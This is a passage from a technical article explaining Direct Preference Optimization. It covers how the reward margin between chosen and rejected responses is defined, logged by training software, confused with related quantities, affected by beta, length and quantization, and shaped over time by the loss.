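# The preference margin in fine-tuning: how the gap between chosen and rejected scores evolves and what it says about a model

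## Preference pairs, the reference model and the training objective

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model. Developers take a prompt and two responses to it, mark one response as better, and adjust the model so that the better response becomes more probable relative to the worse one. They do this for thousands of pairs, often hundreds of thousands. The best-known method is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). During a DPO run, most training software plots the preference margin, which is the model's score for the better response minus its score for the worse one. The training loss falls as this margin grows, so the curve normally rises. Whether the rise means the model is getting better depends on what the scores are.

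### A preference pair

*Thomson* (Chen, Parker et al., 2026) includes some of the preference pairs used to train Thomson, a Thomson Reuters model for legal, tax and journalistic work. In one pair, the task is to summarise an English court practice note for a researcher working on Scottish courts. The note concerns "McKenzie friends", lay people who help someone appearing in court without a lawyer. Both summaries report the limits on what a McKenzie friend may do and warn that the note covers English courts only. But one also says that a court may let a McKenzie friend address it "in exceptional circumstances" and cites a case, though neither that threshold nor the case appears in the note. A second model, acting as a judge, checked each summary's claims against the note and scored the summary with these additions 0.71 for factuality and the other 0.94. The higher-scoring summary became the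 *chosen* response and the lower-scoring one the *rejected* response.

The rejected summary is not terrible, and the two summaries agree on most points. "Chosen" means only that a response is better than its partner, so a chosen response can still be mediocre. DPO also receives only which response scored higher, not by how much. Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of an online textbook on training from human feedback, lists this among DPO's weaknesses, since every pair counts equally even if the original labels were more detailed. Chen and colleagues partly work around the problem by discarding pairs whose factuality scores differ by less than 0.10.

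A person can supply the label, as in the dialogue data that Rafailov and colleagues used, but a strong language model now usually does. A mechanical rule can also supply it. In some of Thomson's pairs, the rejected response answers a research question from memory, sometimes with invented links, and the chosen response starts with a search.

### Supervised fine-tuning and the score of a response

Preference training usually follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every possible next token a probability that depends on the prompt and the tokens so far. SFT raises the probability of each token in the example response.

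Imitation works well when there is one right response. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) points out that in open-ended writing, the reference response is rarely the only good one, and preference pairs can teach relative quality instead. Comparisons also tend to be easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities. Because such products get tiny, everyone works with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the log-probability under a model $\pi$ is

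$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 give a product of 0.09 and a log-probability of about −2.4. A 300-token response whose tokens each have probability 0.7 has a log-probability of about −107, even though each token is likely. Each extra token lowers the total or leaves it unchanged, so long responses tend to have low log-probabilities regardless of quality.

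This is one reason to compare against a second model. The *reference model* is a frozen copy, usually of the SFT checkpoint where preference training starts. DPO scores a response by how much its log-probability has changed from its value under the reference model. When Rafailov and colleagues had no SFT model that matched their preference pairs, they made one by first fine-tuning on only the chosen responses.

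### The Bradley–Terry model and the two-stage method

To train on comparisons one needs a rule that ties them to numbers. The usual rule is a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Suppose that each response has a hidden quality score, its reward $r(x, y)$. The probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

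where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference counts: add 100 to both rewards and the probability stays put. This is a substantive assumption about judges. No set of rewards can reproduce a judge who usually prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

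Before DPO, developers usually applied this model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adds two steps after SFT. They first train a *reward model*, typically the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the pairs, where $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ is the rejected one. In the second step, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the language model to produce responses that score higher.

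A reward model is accurate only for text somewhat like the text it was trained on. The second step therefore carries a penalty for straying:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

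Here $\pi$ is the language model in training (the "policy", in reinforcement learning terms) and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. The KL divergence measures how much the two differ. It is the average, over responses the trained model generates, of how much more probable each response is under that model than under the reference. It is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes divergence from the reference.

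### Deriving the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues begin with this same objective and show that one can optimise it without ever building the reward model.

Fix a prompt and, to keep the formulas short, leave it out of them for now. Dividing the objective by $-\beta$ turns it into something to minimise, the average over $y \sim \pi$ of

$$\log \pi(y) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) - \frac{r(y)}{\beta} = \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

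This would be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution. It isn't, because it does not sum to one over all responses, so divide it by its sum, $Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$. The quantity to minimise becomes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z$, with

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

The term $\log Z$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are equal, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. This policy is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

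On its own this formula is of little practical use, since $Z$ is a sum over every possible response and nobody can compute it. But one can turn the formula around and solve for the reward:

$$r(y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big] + \beta \log Z.$$

Now put this into the Bradley–Terry model, which needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The awkward term $\beta \log Z$ depends on the prompt alone, so it is identical for both responses and cancels. What remains is a probability of preference written entirely in terms of two language models. Replace the unknown optimum $\pi^*$ with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, put the prompt back into the notation, ask for the parameters that make the observed labels most probable, and the result is the DPO loss:

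$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

Each of the two terms inside the sigmoid is an *implicit reward*:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

The reward margin, plotted during training, is the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected response's. Computing the loss for each pair takes four log-probabilities, one for each response from both the model being trained and the reference model. The reference model never changes, so its two log-probabilities can be computed once before training.

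An implicit reward measures how much a response's log-probability has changed relative to the reference model, not how likely the response is. When training starts from the reference model, the implicit reward is initially zero for every response, good or bad. If the log-probability of the 300-token response above rises from −107 to −97, its implicit reward is +1 (with $\beta = 0.1$), but the model would still almost never produce it word for word.

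The cancelled term is an unknown offset that differs between prompts, so implicit rewards can't be compared across prompts. A response with an implicit reward of +2 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a response with +1 on another. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, and they prove that equivalent rewards imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy. They also prove that every class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one reward function of the implicit form, provided the reference model gives every response some probability. DPO can therefore represent every such class.

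The optimum is an idealisation, because the proof allows $\pi$ to be any distribution over responses. A neural network trained for one pass over a finite set of pairs is not guaranteed to reach it.

### What β does

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, equally probable under the reference model, and one has a reward 1 higher than the other. The optimal policy produces the better response 55% of the time with $\beta = 5$, 73% of the time with $\beta = 1$, and almost always with $\beta = 0.1$. The smaller $\beta$ is, the further the same difference in reward moves the optimal policy from the reference model.

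In the loss, $\beta$ determines how far the difference between the chosen and rejected log-probabilities must shift to produce a given reward margin. A margin of 1 requires a shift of 10 at $\beta = 0.1$ and a shift of 2 at $\beta = 0.5$. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. *Index SLM Technical Report* also uses 0.1, for a single pass over more than 100,000 pairs.

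The KL penalty enters the DPO loss implicitly, through the reference model (*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, 2025), rather than as a separate term. Standard DPO generates no text during training, so the loss does not measure how far the model's own outputs have drifted from the reference model's. In practice, $\beta$ therefore influences this drift but does not cap it.

### Two gaps with the same name

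Reward-model training and DPO both produce a gap between chosen and rejected scores, and their loss functions are almost the same. In RLHF, the reward model produces the scores, so a wider gap means that the reward model has become better at telling the training pairs apart, while the language model has not changed. In DPO, the gap is computed from the language model's own probabilities, so widening it changes the language model itself, which is a good part of why the margin is useful to track.

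DPO also trains no second network and requires no generation inside the training loop. Researchers disagree about whether this simplification reduces quality. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or outperformed PPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. Lambert reviews later comparisons and places DPO slightly behind reinforcement learning, but thinks the starting model and the data matter far more than the choice of algorithm.

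### Win rate

The margin is computed on texts already in a dataset. To assess the answers a model writes itself, evaluators commonly use the *win rate*, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's answer to a comparison answer. The judge may be a person, but is more often another language model.

A win rate is hard to interpret without knowing the prompts and the answers used for comparison. Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-4 compare machine summaries of Reddit posts with human-written ones. The DPO model's summaries won about 61% of the time and the PPO model's about 57%. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, the win rates dropped to 36% and 26%.

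The result also depends on the judge. The same paper compared DPO summaries directly with PPO summaries, using both GPT-4 and human raters. GPT-4 preferred the DPO summary 47% of the time when asked only which was better, and 54% when also asked which was more concise. Humans preferred it 58% of the time. The small change in wording reversed which method came out ahead, apparently because GPT-4 favoured long, repetitive summaries more than people did. GPT-4 agreed with a human on 67% to 70% of individual comparisons, depending on the wording, and humans agreed with each other on 65%. The model judge is therefore about as dependable as a second person, which is not very dependable when two methods are close. Lambert adds that model judges also tend to favour text resembling their own.

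### Where the responses come from

*On-policy data* consists of responses generated by the model being trained. The alternative is a dataset collected beforehand, often containing other models' responses. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes on-policy training for Mistral's small models. For each prompt, the current model produces two answers, a reward model ranks them, and the pair goes straight into a DPO update. In contrast, many of the pairs used to train Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, take the chosen response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model. Chen and colleagues mix the two approaches, sometimes using the trained model's own answer as the rejected response when it ranks third or lower among the candidates. Even pairs that start out on-policy go stale as training changes the model, unless the responses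 are regenerated.

Researchers disagree about how much it matters whether the model being trained wrote the responses in its preference pairs. One argument for such on-policy pairs is that the loss then acts on text the model actually produces, and *Ministral 3* reports significantly better alignment with human preferences from online pairs than from fixed ones. The argument for Olmo 3's recipe is that the contrast between the two responses matters more than which model wrote them.

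Preference pairs remain common in published training pipelines, though some prominent pipelines don't use them. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) places DPO between SFT and reinforcement learning. *Jais 2* (2026) describes a DPO stage with over 200,000 pairs for a family of Arabic-centred models. Thomson and the small model in *Limite 1B* (2026) go through DPO before reinforcement learning, and the models in *Apertus 1.5* (2026) go through it afterwards. The pipeline overviews in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) list SFT, reinforcement learning and distillation from teacher models, but no DPO stage. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, calls DPO a path to a solid model but not to the best one, and suspects that most labs have the engineering resources for methods with higher peak performance.

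## What the margin measures, and what it is confused with

Work on preference training uses "margin" and "gap" for at least five quantities. They differ in what does the scoring and in whether they measure how a model has changed or only its current state.

### Margins from the model's own probabilities

The *log-probability margin* is the chosen response's log-probability minus the rejected one's under a single model $\pi$:

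$$\delta_\pi = \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x).$$

A positive value means that the model gives the chosen response the higher probability. The *reward margin*, which DPO software plots, combines this quantity for two models. Regrouping the four log-probabilities in the DPO loss gives

$$m = \hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l) = \beta\,(\delta_\theta - \delta_{\text{ref}}).$$

So the reward margin is $\beta$ times how far training has moved the log-probability margin from the reference model's. It normally starts at zero for every pair, whether or not the model already ranks the pair correctly. In discussions of DPO, "the margin" alone usually means the reward margin.

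A *length-normalised margin* replaces each sum over tokens with an average per token. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, uses

$$m_{\text{norm}} = \frac{\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)}{|y_l|},$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response. The reason was practical. In most of the study's pairs the chosen response was about twice as long as the rejected one, and the model could have separated them on length alone. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, drop the reference model as well. Their score is $\beta$ times the average log-probability, which they consider closer to what guides text generation than DPO's ratio is.

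Dividing each response's score by its length can change the sign of the margin. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of a 300-token chosen response by 30 and that of a 100-token rejected response by 20. With $\beta = 0.1$, the summed margin is −1.0, so the pair counts as wrong. But the log-probability per token fell by only 0.1 for the chosen response and by 0.2 for the rejected one, so the length-normalised margin is slightly positive.

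### Gaps from other scorers

The gap can also come from a separate reward model, as in RLHF. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) uses an independent reward model to score every pair in a dataset, then plots histograms of the gaps. Different reward models produced distributions of similar shape. These gaps don't depend on the language model being trained, so they stay fixed however long DPO runs.

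Different quantities have similar names. Mintlify's *reward trainer* page, which documents a tool for training reward models, lists a logged metric called "margin" with the same short description that DPO software uses (chosen minus rejected), but there it tracks the reward model's progress. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) applies the DPO formula, but to an outside model that had already gone through DPO and to that model's SFT checkpoint. The result describes how another model scores the pair before training begins.

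The reward margin can also be confused with the difference between annotators' scores. UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, includes numerical grades from language-model judges. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, subtract the rejected response's grade from the chosen one's and call the result a "proxy margin", since no human assigned the grades. The standard DPO loss doesn't make the reward margin proportional to this difference. Chittepu and colleagues compared the two using several DPO variants on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. One variant gave the chosen response the higher implicit reward most often, beating the nearest baseline by about 8 percentage points, but another variant's margins tracked the grade differences more closely. A model can therefore rank more pairs correctly while the sizes of its margins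 become a poorer guide to how much better the chosen responses are.

Finally, "margin" can mean a target written into the loss. SimPO's loss for a pair is $-\log \sigma(s_w - s_l - \gamma)$, where $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the chosen and rejected scores and $\gamma$ is the target, a constant the developer picks. Meng and colleagues recommend values between 0.5 and 1.5. *AMaPO* (Deng, Feng and Lei, 2025) varies the target from pair to pair, making it larger where the model ranks the responses wrongly.

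Deng and colleagues also rewrite ordinary DPO in these terms. Since the loss depends on $\beta\delta_\theta - \beta\delta_{\text{ref}}$, one can treat $\beta\delta_{\text{ref}}$ as the target that the model's score gap has to exceed. The target is positive when the reference model already favours the chosen response and negative when it favours the rejected one. It is therefore lowest for the pairs that the reference model gets most wrong.

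### What training software logs

TRL is an open-source training library from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Its official documentation, Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, defines the reward metrics as follows:

- *Chosen reward*: the average implicit reward of the chosen responses.
- *Rejected reward*: the average implicit reward of the rejected responses.
- *Margin*: the average difference between the two.
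- *Accuracy*: the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward.

The trainer also logs the average log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses under the model in training. *DPOMetric*, from a different training library called Twinkle, adds the reference model's log-probabilities, which show where each kind of response started.

The word "reward" misleads newcomers. In a Hugging Face forum thread, *DPO - Metric Interpretation*, a user reported chosen rewards climbing to 15 and rejected rewards falling to −35, and asked what the numbers meant. At TRL's default $\beta$ of 0.1, they would correspond to an average rise of 150 in the log-probability of chosen responses and an average fall of 350 for rejected ones. A log-probability cannot exceed zero, so only a response that started at −150 or below can rise by 150. A rejected response's log-probability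 can fall without limit.

As of March 2026, Hugging Face's quick-start instructions told users that an increasing margin means the model is improving and generating better responses. By August, that sentence was gone. An increasing margin alone can't show that the model generates better responses, because the trainer computes the margin on responses already in the dataset.

All of these figures are averages, and very different batches can have the same average. For example, four pairs with margins of 9.0, 0.2, −0.3 and −0.9 have a mean margin of 2.0, but only half the pairs have a positive margin, and the average loss is 0.67, barely below the 0.69 of an untrained model. Four pairs with margins of exactly 2.0 have the same mean, but their accuracy is 100% and their loss is 0.13. Because one easy pair can raise the average a lot, the margin curve is best read alongside the accuracy and the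 loss, and a histogram of the margins is better still.

At the start of a run, while the model is still identical to the reference, every pair is a tie, so accuracy depends only on how ties are counted. TRL counts a pair as correct only if the chosen reward is strictly higher, so the first reading can be close to 0%. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives ties half credit, which would make it 50%.

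By default, the trainer logs every 10 steps and cuts each sequence, prompt included, to its first 1,024 tokens, according to the copy of the TRL documentation that Mintlify hosts. For long responses, the margin therefore covers only the opening. If the chosen response is better because of its conclusion, the margin may not reflect that difference.

### Reward accuracy and ranking accuracy

The accuracy in the training log is *reward accuracy*, the share of pairs with a positive reward margin. It is easy to confuse with *ranking accuracy*, the share of pairs in which the model gives the chosen response the higher probability. A pair can count as correct under one measure but not the other.

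Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −120 and the rejected one −100, perhaps because the chosen response is longer. The table shows the reference model and two possible outcomes of training with $\beta = 0.1$.

| Model | Chosen log-probability | Rejected log-probability | Log-probability margin | Reward margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −120 | −100 | −20 | 0 | 0.693 |
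| Policy A | −122 | −110 | −12 | +0.8 | 0.371 |
| Policy B | −125 | −130 | +5 | +2.5 | 0.079 |

Under policy A, the chosen response has lost 2 and the rejected one has lost 10. Their implicit rewards are −0.2 and −1.0, and the margin is +0.8. The training log counts this pair as correct, and the loss has fallen by almost half. Yet the model still considers the rejected response $e^{12}$, or about 160,000, times as probable as the chosen one. Only policy B reverses the order. (Both policies also make the chosen response less likely than it was, which the margin does not reveal.)

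Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, worked out exactly when the order reverses. Let $c = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$, the reference model's lead for the rejected response, which is 20 here. Since $c = -\delta_{\text{ref}}$, the reward margin equals $\beta(\delta_\theta + c)$. The ranking is correct when $\delta_\theta \ge 0$, and therefore when the margin is at least $\beta c$. The loss falls steadily as the margin grows, so the condition becomes

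$$\text{loss on the pair} \;\le\; -\log \sigma(\beta c).$$

In the example, $\beta c = 2$ and the threshold is 0.127. Policy A's loss of 0.371 is above the threshold, and policy B's loss of 0.079 is below it.

The threshold shrinks quickly as the rejected response's lead grows. The loss has to fall to 0.007 for a lead of 50, and to about 0.00005 for a lead of 100. Leads of that size need not reflect a strong preference based on quality, since the log-probabilities of two long responses can easily differ by that much. Chen, Malladi and colleagues found that the pairs hardest to correct were substantially longer than the easy ones.

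The opposite mismatch can also occur. If the reference model had given −100 to the chosen response and −120 to the rejected one, a policy that gave them −105 and −110 would have a margin of −1.5. The pair would count as wrong in the log, although the policy still ranks the two responses correctly.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues consider ranking accuracy the more important of the two because people generate text from the trained model, not from its ratio to the reference. But they do not recommend it as a measure of quality. Chosen responses are often longer, which lowers their summed log-probability and can make the ranking look wrong for a reason unrelated to quality. Dividing by length removes that effect, but nobody has a clear way to sample text from length-normalised probabilities.

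It is also debatable whether a wrong ranking is always a failure. Chen, Malladi and colleagues derive what perfect training would produce if the labels recorded the true share $\alpha$ of people who prefer the chosen response:

$$\delta_{\pi^*} = \delta_{\text{ref}} + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

In the worked example, even the ideal policy would rank the chosen response first only if more than 88% of people preferred it. With 80% agreement, the log-probability margin rises from −20 to only about −6 at the optimum.

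In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that the derivation of DPO rests on an unstated assumption that the optimal policy prefers the chosen response. When the reference model is too far wrong for this to hold, they argue, DPO and RLHF pursue different objectives. This claim looks too strong, because the derivation of the DPO loss works for any reference model that gives every response some probability, and the formula above describes the optimum of both methods. Yang and colleagues also accept that RLHF's optimal policy can prefer the rejected response. Their argument does show that the loss can keep falling while the model prefers the wrong response. A developer who wants the model to prefer the chosen response has to add that requirement, as Yang and colleagues do with an extra constraint.

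### How well trained models rank their pairs

Chen, Malladi and colleagues tested publicly available models of about 7 billion parameters, including Llama 2 Chat, Zephyr and Tülu 2, on up to 1,000 examples from each of several common preference datasets. Most of the preference-tuned models had a ranking accuracy below 60%, which is not far from guessing for ordinary pairs. On UltraFeedback, however, a model had to rank four responses in the exact order, which is much harder to do by chance.

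The reference models explain only part of this. On one dataset with several raters per pair, four tuned models ranked 40% to 42% of pairs correctly by summed log-probability and 53% or 54% by average log-probability. For the summed version, the formula for perfect training gave an accuracy of 93% to 99% at the middle of the range of $\beta$ values tried. These ideal figures are probably too high, because a few raters who happen to agree can make a preference look nearly unanimous, but the gap is wide enough that the conclusion still holds.

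The same researchers ran DPO on three models (GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B) with Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues. They followed 1,000 training pairs, sorted by whether the reference model had ranked them correctly. In the Pythia run, which they describe in most detail, fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs had become correctly ranked by the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. The loss fell throughout, mostly because margins kept growing on pairs that the model had ranked correctly from the start. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training but later diverged.

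Later measurements partly agree. Meng and colleagues found that a DPO model ranked only about half of its own training pairs correctly by average log-probability. In Deng and colleagues' experiments with Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, DPO models scored 53% to 56% on RM-Bench, a benchmark of subtle quality differences. One Mistral model was apparently ranking by style, since its accuracy was 90% when the better response also had the better style, 59% when the styles were equal, and 19% when the better response had the worse style.

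The same DPO models had higher ranking accuracy, 65% to 82%, on UltraFeedback pairs like those in training. The two highest figures came from models trained on pairs of their own responses. This fits Chen, Malladi and colleagues' suggestion that on-policy data and stronger reference models should help, though these two models also started from more thoroughly trained checkpoints. DPO therefore doesn't always lead to low ranking accuracy. The finding that few wrong rankings flip is less general, since it comes from three fairly small models and one dataset.

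### Comparing margins across runs

A margin of 2 in one run and 7 in another may not show which model learned more. The most obvious reason is that the margin scales with $\beta$. Policy B's margin of 2.5 would be 12.5 if computed with $\beta = 0.5$. Dividing by $\beta$ removes the difference in units, but two runs trained with different values of $\beta$ will usually have learned different policies as well.

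Response length has a similar effect. If training opens a gap of 0.05 per token between chosen and rejected responses, the margin at $\beta = 0.1$ is 0.25 for 50-token responses and 2.5 for 500-token ones. Summed margins therefore tend to be larger for essays than for one-line answers. Per-token margins avoid this, but they cannot be compared directly with summed ones. A length-normalised margin of 7 on two 200-token responses corresponds to a summed margin of 1,400 at the same $\beta$. TRL offers both kinds of loss, so a reported margin means little without the loss type.

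The reference model sets the zero point. If a developer makes policy B the reference for a second round of training, policy B's margin on the example pair drops from 2.5 to 0, although the model has not changed. TRL can also blend the current model into the reference at intervals during a run. With that option on, the curve shows the margin relative to a changing reference, so a flat stretch does not mean the model has stopped changing.

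The margin also depends on numerical precision, which is easier to overlook. Many developers save memory by storing the base model's weights in 4 bits each instead of 16 and training only a small set of added weights, called an adapter. Yuan trained eight adapters this way for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, on 549 preference pairs about company filings, using length-normalised DPO with $\beta = 0.5$ and an SFT retention term, an added loss that keeps the chosen response likely. The average margin was 7.12 at the end of training, but only 2.95 when Yuan attached the same adapters to the original 16-bit model.

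The results were almost the same on 98 held-out pairs (6.98 in 4-bit and 2.78 in 16-bit), so overfitting does not explain the difference. A mismatched reference does not explain it either, because Yuan scored the reference model in the same precision as the trained model each time. At this $\beta$, a margin of 7 means that tokens in the rejected responses became about 1.2 million times less likely relative to those in the chosen ones, as a geometric average, and a margin of 3 means about 400 times.

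The discrepancy depends on the kind of pair, so a single conversion factor would not correct it. In 378 of the training pairs, the rejected response was a shortened, vaguer version of a long answer. The other 171 pairs contrasted a short command that called the right software tool with one that called the wrong tool.

| Training pairs | Margin in 4-bit | Margin in 16-bit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
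| Long answers | 8.12 | 2.47 | 3.3 |
| Tool commands | 4.92 | 4.02 | 1.2 |
| All pairs | 7.12 | 2.95 | 2.4 |

When measured in 4-bit, the model seems to have learned the long-answer pairs more strongly than the tool commands, but in 16-bit the order is reversed, which the combined average hides. Most of the difference between the two measurements comes from the rejected long answers, whose average log-probability per token fell by 16.2 in 4-bit and 5.0 in 16-bit. The two groups differ in both length and content, so Yuan could not tell which was responsible. The result also comes from only one small model and one training recipe.

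The training algorithm acted on the 4-bit margin, while the 16-bit margin describes the model that users would get if a developer attached the adapter to the full-precision weights. Developers who train in one format and deploy in the other therefore need to measure the margin again in the deployment format.

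## How the training loss moves the margin over time

At the start of a normal DPO run every margin is zero, so the loss on every pair is $-\log\sigma(0) = \ln 2$, or about 0.693. All pairs carry equal weight in the first update. After that the margins spread out, and how much further the loss pushes a pair's margin depends on its current size.

### The weight on each pair

Write $m$ for the reward margin of one pair. The loss on that pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$, and its slope is $-\sigma(-m)$. The margin depends on the model's parameters $\theta$ only through two log-probabilities, so the chain rule gives the full gradient, which *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) writes out token by token:

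$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

Gradient descent steps in the opposite direction, which raises the chosen response's log-probability relative to the rejected one's. The bracket sets the direction of the step and $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ scales it. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is the probability that the rejected response wins under the Bradley–Terry model with the current implicit rewards. It starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.95 for a pair whose margin has fallen to −3. Because it can't exceed 1, even a badly misranked pair gets at most twice its starting weight. As the margin grows, the weight shrinks towards zero. At a margin of 4 it is 0.018, about 1/28 of its starting value.

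### The growth curve

To see how fast a margin grows, take one pair on its own and let the training steps be very small. Each step changes the margin in proportion to the weight and to the squared length of the margin's own gradient:

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = k\,\sigma(-m), \qquad k = \beta^2\,\big\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big\|^2.$$

Here $t$ is the learning rate added up over the steps so far. Now assume that the size of the gradient stays fixed, so that $k$ is a constant. Since $\sigma(-m) = 1/(1+e^m)$, the equation rearranges to $(1+e^m)\,dm = k\,dt$, and integrating from $m=0$ gives

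$$m + e^m = 1 + kt.$$

With $k=1$, the curve passes through these points:

| Margin | Weight $\sigma(-m)$ | Loss | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.313 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.127 | 8 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 58 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 408 |

Early in training, the margin grows linearly at a rate of $k/2$. Later it is close to $\ln(kt)$, so each doubling of the training time adds only about 0.7. Going from a margin of 4 to 6 takes about six times as long as going from 0 to 4. The loss by itself therefore produces a curve that climbs steeply and then flattens. The flattening doesn't show that the model has run out of things to learn, and the slow rise afterwards doesn't necessarily mean that it is still learning anything useful.

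The weak part of this argument is the assumption that the gradient stays fixed. A language model turns raw scores, called logits, into token probabilities. Raising the logit of a token with probability $p$ changes its log-probability at a rate of $1-p$, a factor that also appears in the token-level gradients in *The Alignment Paradox* (2026). This rate is 0.01 for a chosen token with probability 0.99, and 0.99 for a rejected token that training has pushed down to 0.01. So the chosen side of the gradient can fade as its tokens become near-certain, while the rejected side does not fade in this way.

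The optimiser also affects how fast margins grow. Most DPO runs use Adam or a close variant, which divides each update by a running estimate of recent gradient size. When all the gradients shrink together, Adam partly offsets this, and margins can keep climbing faster than the formula predicts. A learning rate that decays to zero instead flattens the curve, whatever the size of the margins.

Since $k$ in the formula contains $\beta^2$, a smaller $\beta$ makes the margin grow more slowly under plain gradient descent, even though it is supposed to leave the model freer to move. Im and Li (2024), in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, explain that these effects are compatible because, with a small $\beta$, the parameters have to change more to achieve the same fall in loss. A smaller $\beta$ therefore moves the model further from its starting point, but more slowly.

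### When the margin has a finite target

So far every label has pointed the same way. Suppose instead that many annotators judge the same pair and a share $\alpha$ of them prefer the response marked as chosen. If the training data contain all their votes, the average loss on the pair is

$$-\alpha \log\sigma(m) - (1-\alpha)\log\sigma(-m).$$

Its slope is $\sigma(m) - \alpha$, which is zero when $\sigma(m) = \alpha$. The ideal margin is therefore

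$$m^* = \log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

The margin settles at 1.1 when 75% of annotators agree and at 2.2 when 90% do. Above that value, the minority's votes lower the margin more than the majority's votes raise it. The value does not depend on $\beta$, and it agrees with the formula for perfect training that Chen, Malladi and colleagues derived.

At $\alpha = 1$ the ideal margin is infinite. Chen, Malladi and colleagues warn against confusing truly unanimous preferences with a dataset that records only one person's opinion. When only one opinion is recorded, the true $\alpha$ might be 0.7, which would make the ideal margin 0.85, but the loss includes only that single vote and has no minimum at any finite margin. They note that the vast majority of preference datasets either use one rater per pair or release only the majority verdict. In ordinary DPO, then, the labels on a pair almost never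 set a finite target for its margin. Instead, the margin stops growing when training ends or when the other pairs limit it.

### IPO, the hinge loss and SimPO

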